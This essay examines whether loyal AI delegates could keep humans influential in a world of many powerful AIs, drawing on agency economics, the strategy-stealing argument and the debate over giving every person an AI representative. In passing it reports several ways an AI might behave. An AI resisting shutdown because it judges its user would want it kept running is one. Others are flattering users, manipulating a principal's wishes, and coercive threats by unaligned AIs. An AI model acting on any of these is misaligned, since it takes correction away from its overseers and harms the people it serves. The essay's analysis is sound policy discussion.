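# Can AI delegates secure humans a place in a world of many powerful AIs?

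## The claim that humans count because AIs serve them

An AI delegate (some authors say "AI representative") is an AI system that decides and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, a term from economics and law. An early commercial example was Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. The chapter *Automating supervision of AI delegates* distinguishes delegates from tools by their flexibility and autonomy. The user of a tool must know which of its fixed controls to press, whereas a delegate takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps itself.

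Delegates bear on a larger question, which is what becomes of humans if AI systems grow far more capable than they are. Much of the writing on that question describes AI systems that seize control suddenly. Another possibility is a many-AI order, a world in which several powerful AI systems coexist and none dominates. Humans would be weak parties in such a world, slower and worse informed than the systems around them. Some people expect them to keep their say all the same, because each of those systems would be working for a human. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

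1. Several powerful AI systems coexist, and none can simply overrule the others.
2. Each of them acts for some human and tries to do what that human wants.
3. Whatever the systems settle among themselves, whether by trade or by threat, is therefore a settlement between human interests.
4. So humans have standing: the powerful actors must take human interests into account, even though no human is powerful in his or her own right.

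Some people already have this kind of standing. When a six-year-old inherits a third of a family company, her guardian votes her shares, and the other owners have to consider her interests. She has no business skills, and her only power comes from the law that makes the shares hers.

The argument is attractive because all it needs from each AI is loyalty. Nobody has to settle what is right and build it into a machine, or trust one benevolent system with the future. Any conflicts between the delegates would be over things humans already quarrel about.

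"Every AI serves some human" does not imply "every human has an AI that serves them". If forty powerful AIs worked for forty billionaires, the second premise would be true, but the conclusion would hold for only those forty people. Anyone who uses the argument to reassure everyone else has to defend the stronger claim, that every human has such an AI, separately.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

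The second premise relies on a narrow sense of the word "alignment". In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This is called intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motive. Suppose an assistant buys apples for his employer because he believes she likes them, when she prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her in Christiano's sense, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. An intent-aligned AI can likewise misread an instruction or miss a harmful side effect. It can even build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about the person it serves would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned in this sense.

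An intent-aligned AI need not have good values. If its principal is a fraudster, it helps with the fraud. An AI that overrides its principal for the good of mankind may have admirable values, but it is not intent-aligned. The delegate argument requires intent-aligned AIs. If the powerful AIs instead cared about people, humans would count for a different reason, and only for as long as the AIs continued to care.

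"What the principal wants" is the vaguer half of the definition, as Christiano acknowledged at the time. It could mean what she asks for now, what she would ask for if she knew what the delegate knows, or what she would decide after a year's thought. A delegate that acts on her immediate requests may do her a good deal of harm. The definition also doesn't specify why the AI is trying to do what she wants. It may share her goals, or it may be working in exchange for something, like an employee. A delegate working for payment has a reason to serve her only while the payment is worth having, which is poor security for people whose labour and savings may be losing their value.

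Loyalty also doesn't guarantee skill. If a rival's AI talks a woman into a ruinous contract despite her own delegate's best efforts to stop it, she loses the money even though her delegate was aligned. With a single user and a single assistant, we can treat this as an ordinary shortcoming that better models will fix. In a world of many AIs, the rival's models improve too, so her delegate may still be outmatched.

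### What delegation costs

People have long worked through agents, and economists have a standard account of what it costs them. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives him some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. She can spend money on watching and restraining him (monitoring costs), and he can spend money on guarantees that he will not harm her, or will compensate her if he does (bonding costs). His decisions will usually still differ from the ones that are best for her, and the residual loss is what that difference costs her, measured in money. Agency costs are the sum of the three.

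Suppose a woman is selling her house through an estate agent on a 1.5 per cent commission. Another month of viewings would probably raise the price by €8,000, but the agent would earn only €120 of that for a month of working Saturdays, so he urges her to accept the current offer. She pays €400 for an independent valuation, which is monitoring. He has paid €200 for insurance that would compensate her if he misled her, which is bonding. With the valuation in hand, she holds out for a while and gets €5,000 of the extra €8,000. The residual loss is about €3,000, which brings the agency costs to about €3,600. Spending another €4,000 on surveillance to recover the last €3,000 would leave her worse off. A sensible principal tolerates some disloyalty because checking is expensive, and this will also be true of people with AI delegates.

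An AI delegate need not take a commission. If it really is intent-aligned, there is also none of the conflict of interest between principal and agent that drives Jensen and Meckling's analysis. Agency costs are then lower, but not zero. The principal still bears the cost of honest mistakes, and because she cannot observe the delegate's motives, she has to pay for some checking even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

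Checking AI agents may also work less well than checking people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics and law of agency to AI, and argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction sets the goal but leaves almost everything else to the agent, including which platforms to avoid, whether and how often to come back for consent, and whether to pass parts of the job to other agents. Kolt also quotes the American common-law definition of agency, under which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". An AI system that acts on someone's behalf but that nobody can steer meets only part of that definition.

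Many of the most capable delegates will presumably work for firms and states rather than individual people. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating a firm as a person with intentions of its own. For them it is a legal fiction through which individuals with conflicting aims contract with one another, and it behaves more like a market than a person. It is therefore unclear which humans an AI serves when it works for a firm. Formally they may be the shareholders, but in practice the firm's conduct results from bargaining among managers, lenders, staff and owners, with agency costs at every level. This makes the second premise of the delegate argument much weaker for a firm's AI than for a personal assistant, because several more agency relationships separate the firm from any particular human, and that human's interests can be lost in each. If AI replaces the managers and staff, fewer people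 will take part in the bargaining.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI steadily replaces humans, without a revolt or a coup. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what humans will accept. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service, for example, has a motive to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, that dependence ends and the deliberate controls weaken too. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when economic power buys favourable laws that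 bring in more economic power. Humans may eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. All this can happen without any AI disobeying, while each system faithfully pursues its own local goal. Kulveit and colleagues therefore deny that aligning individual AI systems is sufficient. They still recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests with high fidelity and keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out.

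*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this thesis and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. A more direct challenge comes from people who put more trust in delegates. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that giving every human a competitive, aligned representative would resolve most of these concerns. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that this would help at the margin. Both want people to have delegates, but they disagree about how much loyal delegates can do when firms and states are also acting.

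### The conditions

For the delegate argument to secure standing for people in general, at least seven conditions must hold. Each can hold to a degree, so a delegate that serves its principal well nine times in ten still gives her some standing. A failure may affect one person or everyone, depending on which condition is not met.

1. Humans can keep their influence by copying their rivals. If an AI that answers to no human has ways of gaining ground that a loyal delegate cannot use, the loyal ones fall behind and the balance goes with them. The strategy-stealing argument, which holds that humans with aligned AI can copy any such method, is the main reason for thinking this condition holds.

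2. People's delegates can hold their own against those of firms and states. The proposal to give every person an aligned representative depends heavily on this. An experiment called Project Deal gives some evidence of what happens when one side has the better negotiator.

3. Everyone has one. The argument offers nothing to people without a delegate, and they may end up worse off than before, because they will be bargaining unaided against people who have one.

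4. Delegates serve their principals' interests and not merely their approval. A satisfied customer is easy to measure and a well-served one is not, so a developer can end up training for the wrong thing. OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering is the best-known instance, and a study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, looks for the problem in ordinary use.

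5. Principals can follow what their delegates do and correct it. Programmers who use coding agents already face this choice every day. They can review each decision, which is slow, or let the agent run and look at the result.

6. Delegates keep answering to their principals. A delegate that starts out loyal may later take orders from a stranger or go its own way. The evidence here comes from a red-team study, in which researchers deliberately tried to make agents misbehave, and from the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

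7. There is a living, identifiable principal. Loyalty needs an object. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a public following, raises the question of what to say about an agent that seems to have no owner, and software that pays for its own upkeep raises it more sharply. The principal may also have died. English law met a version of that problem in the will of Peter Thellusson, a merchant who died in 1797 and left instructions for his fortune to go on accumulating for decades. Registries of agents and liability laws are attempts to secure this last condition by tying every agent to a person who must answer for it.

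## The strategy-stealing argument: matching any rival's path to influence

Loyal delegates protect their principals only if they can keep up with AIs that answer to nobody. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known argument that they can. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player can't be at a disadvantage because she could have copied the other's strategy.

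Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI, which serves no human, controls the other 1 per cent. Then the argument runs as follows:

1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources.
2. Each group has AI as capable as the rival, and can gain influence as effectively as the rival can.
3. The world now contains 100 parties of equal size and ability. By symmetry, each should expect one hundredth of the influence over the long-run future.
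4. So the human groups together should expect 99 per cent of it.

Step 2 is the strategy-stealing assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence.

The 99 per cent is an expected value. If the 100 parties fought until one of them owned everything, the conclusion would still be true, provided the AI won only one time in a hundred. But 98 of the human groups would have nothing.

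### Taylor's theorem about coalitions

Step 3 relies on a result by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, she considers a game in which each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know. She makes three assumptions:

- The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so nothing the players do can enlarge or shrink the prize. This is what "unit sum" means.
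- The game is symmetric. A player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who she is, so if two players swapped actions they would also swap shares.
- The large coalition knows the strategies of the other coalitions.

Taylor proves that for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99 per cent.

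In the proof, the large coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing coalition, and each team plays the opponents' strategy, making its own random choices. The teams and the opponents are now interchangeable, so they all expect the same share, which is at most 1/k. The teams do not have to coordinate with one another. Taylor points this out because a small coalition can presumably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a secret shared by the whole majority would be hard to keep.

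A commenter under Taylor's post noted that this guarantee is the best available, and a game with five players shows why. Each stakes €1 and picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour divide the €5. (If everyone picks the same colour, they get their money back.) Two of the players are allies, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The other three have 60 per cent of the stakes but can win at most half the prize, €2.50, by splitting two and one between the colours. Two of them can copy the allies exactly, but the third always loses his euro, and the allies get half of it.

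A group that makes up less than half may have no protection at all. Taylor describes a game that amounts to guessing a number. Suppose each of 100 players picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. A coalition of 51 can secretly draw a number at random and all pick it, which leaves each outsider one chance in a thousand of matching them. Similarly, Christiano observes that many people gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values, which works better for those whose values are common. Only a majority can copy such a strategy from its rivals.

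It therefore matters a great deal whether humans with loyal AIs would start with most of the resources. In a comment on Christiano's post, fellow alignment researcher Rohin Shah wondered how the world would reach the 99 per cent starting point. If people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, he would expect unaligned systems to get most of the resources. He could imagine the 99 per cent case if people had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned AIs appeared by accident or because somebody built them maliciously.

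Taylor herself points out that copying a rival is difficult because what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. The owner of a port can't profit by doing exactly what the owner of a copper mine does. An "action" in the game therefore has to mean something like a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from a rival's behaviour. Christiano answers that the aligned AI can find its plan by the same procedure the rival used, without needing to watch the rival, if the two are equally capable.

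### Why the influence has to be flexible

In the stock example, an unaligned AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and it can start planning for that today. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so copying the AI's strategy helps them only if it gains them flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can decide how to use later.

Money fits this description well, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as the paperclip AI and pay the profits into a different account. Other kinds of influence don't transfer so easily. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which some manoeuvre advances one set of values and has no counterpart for any other. He concedes that there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail.

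### Failures that loyal AI does not remove

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing argument could fail. He considers misalignment the most important, because if nobody can make a smart AI loyal, building one is a good way to pursue a goal like making paperclips but doesn't help people pursue their own goals. The delegate argument already assumes loyal AIs, so the question here is how much could still go wrong with them.

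One problem is that humans are fragile. A delegate has to keep its principal alive, because she wants to live and because it needs her to tell it what she wants. A paperclip AI has no one to protect, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on without facing the same threat in return. People may be able to threaten the complicated infrastructure that machines depend on, and Christiano leaves open which side is more vulnerable. As a last resort, he suggests putting some humans into cold storage and reviving them later. He thinks this would work, that most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

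A rival may not have to kill anyone if it can change the principal's mind. Suppose a man owns a forest, and his delegate manages it as he wishes. A rival's AI spends a year befriending him, until he wants to sell. The delegate, loyal throughout, then sells the forest. It could have blocked the rival's messages, but then he would have lost touch with part of the world, and his delegate would have been choosing what he hears. An AI with a fixed goal can avoid this dilemma, because nobody it talks to has the authority to change the goal.

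Persuasion may also favour some causes over others. As long as humans have votes and money, values that are easy to argue for will attract more of both. A delegate can copy every technique in a rival's campaign and still lose if its principal's values are harder to explain.

Threats are a problem for the theorem because Taylor assumes that the prize is fixed, and a war can destroy it. If the AI with 1 per cent threatened to wipe out everything unless it got 20, the humans would lose 19 points by giving in and all 99 if they refused and the AI carried out the threat. The AI would lose only 1 point. The humans could commit themselves never to give in, and if the AI believed them it would have no reason to make the threat. But the symmetry argument doesn't predict who would commit first. In a comment grouping the ways Christiano says strategy-stealing can fail, Lukas Finnveden adds a less dramatic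 case. A party with a small share of the future has little reason to spend money on preventing extinction, because it benefits from what the larger parties spend and can put its own money into growth.

The rivals may find it easier to cooperate, too. Two AIs that both want paperclips can pool everything they have, and each can check that the other is still making paperclips, whereas two groups of humans want complicated and partly conflicting things, so they will haggle. This does no harm in Taylor's game, because whatever one human team loses to another stays on the human side, but outside the game quarrels use up resources. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that even fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve collective-action problems, though he isn't certain. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat,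 and asks whether the diplomats could stop it. He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

### Spending

Humans also want things now, such as houses, holidays and medical care, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything it has. Suppose the AI invests its 1 unit of resources and the humans invest a tenth of their 99, or 9.9. Even if both earn the same return, the AI's share of later influence rises from 1 per cent to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent.

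Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. If the humans set 9.9 units aside and never spend them, the AI's share stays at 9 per cent. But people with wealth often live on the returns, which gives the AI a continuing advantage. Suppose both sides earn 10 per cent a year, and the AI reinvests all of it while the humans reinvest a tenth and spend the rest. The AI's holdings then grow by 10 per cent a year and the humans' by 1 per cent, so the AI overtakes them after about 54 years. A good delegate would warn its principal about this. If she understood the warning and still preferred to spend the money on holidays, an intent-aligned delegate would follow her wishes.

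The same thing happens between humans. Someone with €100,000 who needs €90,000 of it to live on can invest €10,000, while someone with €100 million who spends €1 million can invest €99 million. The richer person started with 1,000 times as much money but can invest 9,900 times as much. An estate like Thellusson's can invest an even larger share, since its owner is dead and spends nothing. Strategy-stealing would at best preserve the existing inequality between people, and differences in spending would widen it.

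### Present wishes and long-run success

People make other mistakes besides spending too much, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who argued with Christiano at length under the post, thinks human error is a problem for the whole approach. A person makes worse decisions than an ideal strategist with her goals would. If her delegate respects her mistakes, it will do worse than an AI that corrects for them, especially when rivals can exploit those mistakes.

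Wei Dai sees a fundamental tension between an AI being corrigible, by which he means respecting its user's short-term preferences, and competing successfully over the long run. A rival's strategy may be too subtle for the user to understand, and then it is hard to see how she could have her AI copy it. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that her opponent is getting the better position, but knowing this does not help her. Her only remedy is to let her own AI choose every move, playing to win, and to give up any preferences about how to play.

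Christiano replied that he meant broader wishes. The user says something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Wei Dai was not satisfied, because in earlier writings Christiano had described AIs that learn much narrower wishes, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes when he argued that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive.

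Christiano answered that the narrow methods were steps in training, and that people would eventually use a more capable AI produced with their help. He also explained that by "preferences" he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through under ideal conditions. He argued that this idea is indispensable because a user surrounded by far smarter systems can't tell whether she is in control. An AI that respects her wish to be in control therefore has to do more than make her believe she is.

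I think Christiano's answer deals with the chess example fairly well. A player who hands over every move can still collect the trophy, and a person can give the instruction "gain me resources, and let me decide later what to do with them" without following the details. His answer works less well if she cares how her delegate gains the resources. Suppose the winning move is to buy up her neighbours' homes and evict them. Either the delegate asks her and may have to forgo the move, or it acts on its own estimate of what she would say after reflection.

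That estimate could be wrong, and she may be unable to correct it. Wei Dai pointed out that if an AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist her attempts to shut it down. Christiano accepted that, as a precaution, people may want to keep the power to correct an AI in every case, even where they wouldn't want it on reflection. But then the AI is again exposed to its user's mistakes. A principal who insists on understanding and correcting what her delegate does will have to forgo copying some of her rivals' strategies.

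He also mentioned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A delegate can't prevent this mistake for people who never acquire one. The mistake is worse than staying out of the competition because it increases the unaligned share of resources at the start.

### Rivals whose values are an advantage

Like the humans it competes with, a paperclip AI wants resources so that it can make something with them. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if a rival's values themselves help it to win. He supposes that technical alignment has succeeded and that AIs do almost all the work. Human values can still direct that work, much as a parent's concern for her children directs the security guard she hires to protect them.

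Carlsmith worries less about arms races and similar waste than about what he calls locusts, agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to make an agreement, and he is optimistic that better technology will help them keep it. Locusts are different. Suppose a fleet could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up the one it is in. The paperclip AI wants the next galaxy for paperclips and would happily sign a treaty against burning. A locust has no reason to sign, because it wants to burn the galaxy. Humans could copy the locust, but they would use up the resources they were competing for.

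Some of his other examples are more familiar. A rival may be willing to lie and cheat when a decent person isn't, and her loyal delegate has to accept that disadvantage. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that she could not accept. A rival that doesn't care whether its successors share its values avoids the effort she puts into making sure that hers do. And an agent that never stops to check whether it is making a mistake may be quicker.

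In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that it is a little "cheat-sy" to choose the rival from the space of all possible values. Hardly anyone would expect good values to have no disadvantage against any conceivable competitor, and the worst competitor may never exist. An audience member said that there are no locusts now and that the first ones would be only half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that competition would still favor a shift in that direction, because agents who come to value growth for its own sake may have an edge.

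One commenter on the published talk estimated that letting locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the expected value of the future, because they put the probability of defence dominance, in which whoever reaches a resource first can hold it easily, at perhaps 80 per cent. Carlsmith says that he is no expert on the physics and is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. I don't see what evidence could support a figure like 80 per cent at present. Defence dominance also doesn't help anyone who arrives late. The same commenter worries that a race to launch space probes would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. That race matters more if the first to arrive can keep what they find. The commenter also raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space itself collapses into a lower-energy state. If agents could trigger it, one with very few resources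 might destroy everything.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least against locusts. He mentions bans on creating such agents and limits on space colonisation or military build-up. These measures frighten him because they could lead to totalitarian control or stagnation. They also fit poorly with the delegate argument, which assumes that no power can overrule the others. A coalition of delegates might enforce them. Shah similarly suggested that in Christiano's case, humans with 99 per cent of the resources could coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI instead of just keeping pace with it. But a coalition would have to act while the locusts were still weak, and it would need the cooperation that Duvenaud doubts.

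### People with nothing to invest

Even if all these failures turned out to be minor, strategy-stealing would only preserve the shares that people start with. Someone who owns a millionth of the world's resources could expect to keep about a millionth, and someone who owns nothing could expect to end up with nothing.

This group would not be small. Most people live mainly on what they earn from work, and Carlsmith argues that human labour will be wildly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that humans would therefore lose their economic power, because they will still own capital after wages disappear and superhuman AI can invest the income for them. But the same passage concedes that only a small fraction of humans will own capital. When a member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness by giving people what they want,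 he answered that markets respond to demand in proportion to the money behind it.

Taylor's theorem doesn't cover how a coalition splits what it wins, and Christiano's division of humanity into 99 groups can obscure this. The groups have equal resources and, in a world of eight billion people, would average about 80 million members each. If ten members own everything their group has, the group can keep its full hundredth of the future while the other 80 million or so get nothing.

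By this argument, people who already hold resources can reasonably expect to keep their place by default, if humans with loyal AIs together hold a large majority of resources and don't spend too much of it. People without resources have to get some first, through a vote, a legal entitlement or somebody's generosity. An AI adviser could help them ask, but it can't copy an investor's strategy without money.

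## The proposal of an aligned AI representative for every person

For people without savings, how early their delegates arrive matters a good deal. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, published in May 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that every human should have a competitive, aligned AI representative before people lose power. For most people, that means while employers still need their work and politicians still need their votes. The term "intelligence curse" comes from a set of essays of that name by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, and refers to what happens when states and companies no longer need human labour and so lose their main reason to invest in people.

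The delegate would follow its principal's instructions and advise her. It would invest her savings as competitively as anyone else's, which is the strategy-stealing argument applied to a single household. It would tell her when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, or might change her mind after more thought, unless she asked it to stop.

Greenblatt also wants delegates to notice when shareholders are losing control of a company, or voters are losing control of a democracy. Suppose the directors of a shipping company propose a rule change that would stop shareholders from dismissing them, and put it on page 140 of a document that nobody reads. A man who owns €2,000 of the shares would normally throw the document away. His delegate reads it and tells him what the change does, and the delegates of 60,000 other small shareholders do the same. Together, the shareholders vote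 it down. The delegates only have to read everything, which is impractical for small shareholders but doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

A correct warning can still be ignored. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares the delegates to climate scientists, who have described the dangers of warming in detail without getting governments to do enough about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, at least about leaders. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and if alignment is solved, truthful assistants can explain to the people who run them that their present course ends in catastrophe. I think the result depends mainly on what the person warned can do. The shareholders in the example could settle the matter with a vote, but a president whose assistant warns her about an arms race can't end the race on her own.

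Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half. He offers the proposal as the best response for people who worry about gradual disempowerment, which isn't his own main worry. He doubts that all humans would lose power this way, though he thinks a smaller group of humans could well end up with most of it. He is unsure whether good AI advisers would arrive before much of the damage was done.

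### Letting other firms train for loyalty

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and each decides how its own models behave. Someone who wants a model that puts her first has to take what these companies offer. Greenblatt's companion measure, mandatory interoperability, would change that by requiring AI companies, through a law or an industry norm, to let outsiders customise their models and, in particular, try to align them differently.

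Outsiders could do more than write instructions for a chatbot. They could fine-tune a model, which means training it further to change its weights (the numbers that determine what it does). They could also add components that read what is going on inside it. The AI company might run this service itself, with inspectors checking that it doesn't tamper with the results. Or it might give the model's weights to several secure third parties that would run the service instead, which Greenblatt considers more robust.

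A tenants' association could then hire a small firm to turn a leading model into a delegate for tenants, even if the country's biggest landlord was one of the AI company's best customers. A rival firm could offer the association a more loyal version. The AI company would still be paid whenever anyone used the model, so Greenblatt thinks its profits might stay roughly the same, but it could no longer use its terms of service to control what people used the model for. He compares this to Chromium, the shared software that several competing web browsers are built on. Under his proposal, every version would still have tight restrictions covering bioweapons and similar dangers.

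He prefers this to forcing companies to publish their weights, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model. But some readers doubted that fine-tuning would achieve much. One said that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning takes away neither. The same reader added that models are already trained to be helpful, and that most people have little useful personal information that they couldn't include in their instructions. Another reader replied that the firms doing the fine-tuning could take a share of the profits and push prices down. The Intelligence Curse also disputes the point about instructions. Drago and Laine expect a model to need detailed alignment to its individual user before it can act for her in most of economic life.

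The gap between public and private models needs a separate remedy, and Greenblatt suggests pressing companies to release their models more often. Competition over loyalty also depends on customers being able to recognise it. People can compare two browsers by using them for an afternoon, but a delegate that quietly favours its maker may be just as pleasant to use as one that doesn't. Customers will then choose delegates for their pleasantness rather than their loyalty.

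### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit responded in June 2025 by asking who else would get a delegate. He supposes, purely for illustration, that humans now hold 60 per cent of the agency in the world, corporations 20 and states 20. If only individual people received AI delegates, the human share would grow, but somebody would have to explain why the AI companies and the US government would go without. If they get delegates too, the delegates will differ in strength. Every citizen might be guaranteed a delegate of some minimum strength, while anyone willing to pay for more computation would get a much more powerful one.

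A large company can already hire better lawyers than the person suing it, and Kulveit thinks AI will make this kind of inequality worse. Today both sides think with human brains, and the company's argument often can't be better than the best one that a single person on its side comes up with, so a clever plaintiff sometimes wins. If she relies on a cheap model while the company runs a far more capable one with plenty of compute, he expects her to lose.

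Kulveit also thinks that organisations have more to gain than individuals from moving their thinking onto computers, and writes that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A human brain is well suited to running one person, but a company has to spread its thinking over thousands of brains, so messages get garbled and decisions wait until an executive is available. AI can remove most of these problems, which an individual doesn't have.

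His third point would apply even if companies had more AIs than individuals but not better ones. A company can design its AIs to share everything and work towards one plan, while a thousand customers' delegates all have different instructions. Someone would have to find a way to get those delegates to act together.

The first of these arguments depends on how much extra intelligence is worth, and Kulveit calls it a bet. He says the field lacks a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the bargains people can reach. His research group had started experiments in which AIs bargained with one another, but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money. Project Deal has since produced some evidence. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that the returns to intelligence either rise or fall. They expect high returns in races, such as high-speed trading, and limited returns where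 the outcome depends on a particular piece of information.

A dispute over a tenant's deposit is closer to the second case. The outcome depends on the lease and the photographs of the carpet, and a modest model can read a lease as well as a brilliant one can. But the stronger side often has some choice about where to use its advantage. Here the landlord's AI wrote the lease, and it could have spent a week looking for terms that no modest model would think to question.

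One reader asked Kulveit why companies would end up doing things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. If Greenblatt's delegates keep shareholders informed and shareholders keep control, a company's powerful AI makes its human owners powerful. I think this is a reasonable answer for people who own a lot of shares, but it doesn't help their tenants, customers or former employees, who have to deal with the same AI without owning it.

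Kulveit still thinks personal delegates are worth having, because without them only companies and states would be well represented. His remedy is a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens, with institutions designed to preserve what individuals can do. He doesn't explain in the post how to keep a state that way, which matters because gradual disempowerment is partly a theory of why states neglect citizens whose taxes and labour they no longer need.

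He also worries about where people's wishes come from, but left that for another post. A culture made largely by AI might change a whole population's wishes, much as the rival's AI changed the forest owner's, and faithful delegates would carry out the new ones.

### Getting a delegate, and having something to bargain with

Other readers of Greenblatt's post raised more practical objections. One argued that delegates would come either too early or too late. While AI models are still limited, their value depends on the skill and attention of whoever uses them. A cleaner with two jobs would use her delegate for half an hour on a Sunday evening, against a corporate legal department whose staff work with theirs all week. By the time models are good enough that the user's skill no longer matters, they will also be good enough to have replaced the cleaner.

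The same commenter asked who would run the system. Somebody would have to train billions of delegates to be loyal to their individual users and pay for the computing that poor people couldn't afford. Even a reasonable-sounding rule that every delegate must obey the law before its user would let a government change what the delegates do by rewriting the law.

A reply to this comment objected to treating "the powers that be" as a single group. In the United States, people who now hold great power were outcasts in many circles a few years ago, and they still need support from other groups to pass a bill. Some of these groups would try to corrupt a system of public delegates and others would try to protect it, each with the help of powerful AI. The person replying still expected middlemen to take a cut of any public money. Such divisions protect the public less on questions where the powerful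 agree. Two parties that disagree about taxes, immigration and war might easily agree that public delegates shouldn't help citizens organise a third party.

The commenter's last objection was that if a labourer lost his job to robots, his delegate would have nothing to bargain with. The commenter asked sarcastically whether the AIs would organise the unemployed to march on the data centres.

Greenblatt would have to answer that the delegate should have started earlier. He wants people to negotiate while they still have power, with AI advice if possible. Suppose 300,000 warehouse workers learn from their delegates that robots will probably replace them within four years. A strike today would stop deliveries across the country, so they can demand a tenth of the company's shares in return for cooperating with the change. In five years, a strike would no longer stop deliveries. A delegate that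 explains this in time may help them more than a much cleverer one that arrives later.

Votes should last longer than the ability to strike, provided elections still decide things. Greenblatt favours redistributing wealth and preserving democracy, but thinks campaigning for them now is a less efficient use of effort than his own proposals. Drago and Laine would tie each AI agent to one person, who would earn an income from its work, and the state would tax that person rather than the agent. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The scheme would give an unemployed labourer a source of income, but his agent would compete with companies' thousands of better agents, and I don't see why a customer would hire his.

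Another commenter, replying to Kulveit, suggested that people left powerless might leave society. Fusion power, nanotechnology and biotechnology could allow small groups to live alone in space colonies without losing much by being isolated. But people with no money couldn't buy a space colony unless it became extraordinarily cheap.

### An assembly of equal delegates

A government could keep some people's delegates from being stronger than others'. A commenter on Kulveit's post described a scheme in which the state runs one AI for each citizen, all equally powerful and each adjusted to its citizen's values. These AIs would debate under established rules in a kind of parliament.

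Part of the appeal is that ordinary people can't follow most of what a legislature does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but that they lack the capacity to handle themselves. Law would then reflect their actual interests, rather than politicians' beliefs about those interests, corrected by an election every few years. The paper also expresses caution about replacing human participation altogether.

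The designers of such an assembly would have to decide whose judgement the delegates use. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) recounts political theorists' long-standing distinction between representatives who act as mouthpieces for their constituents and trustees, who do what they themselves think best. Edmund Burke famously argued for trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. If a woman opposes a new reservoir because she has misread the map, a mouthpiece votes against it and a trustee votes for it. Mouthpieces reproduce everyone's mistakes, while trustees rely on millions of private judgements by AI systems about what the people they represent would think if they knew more, and few of those people will ever check.

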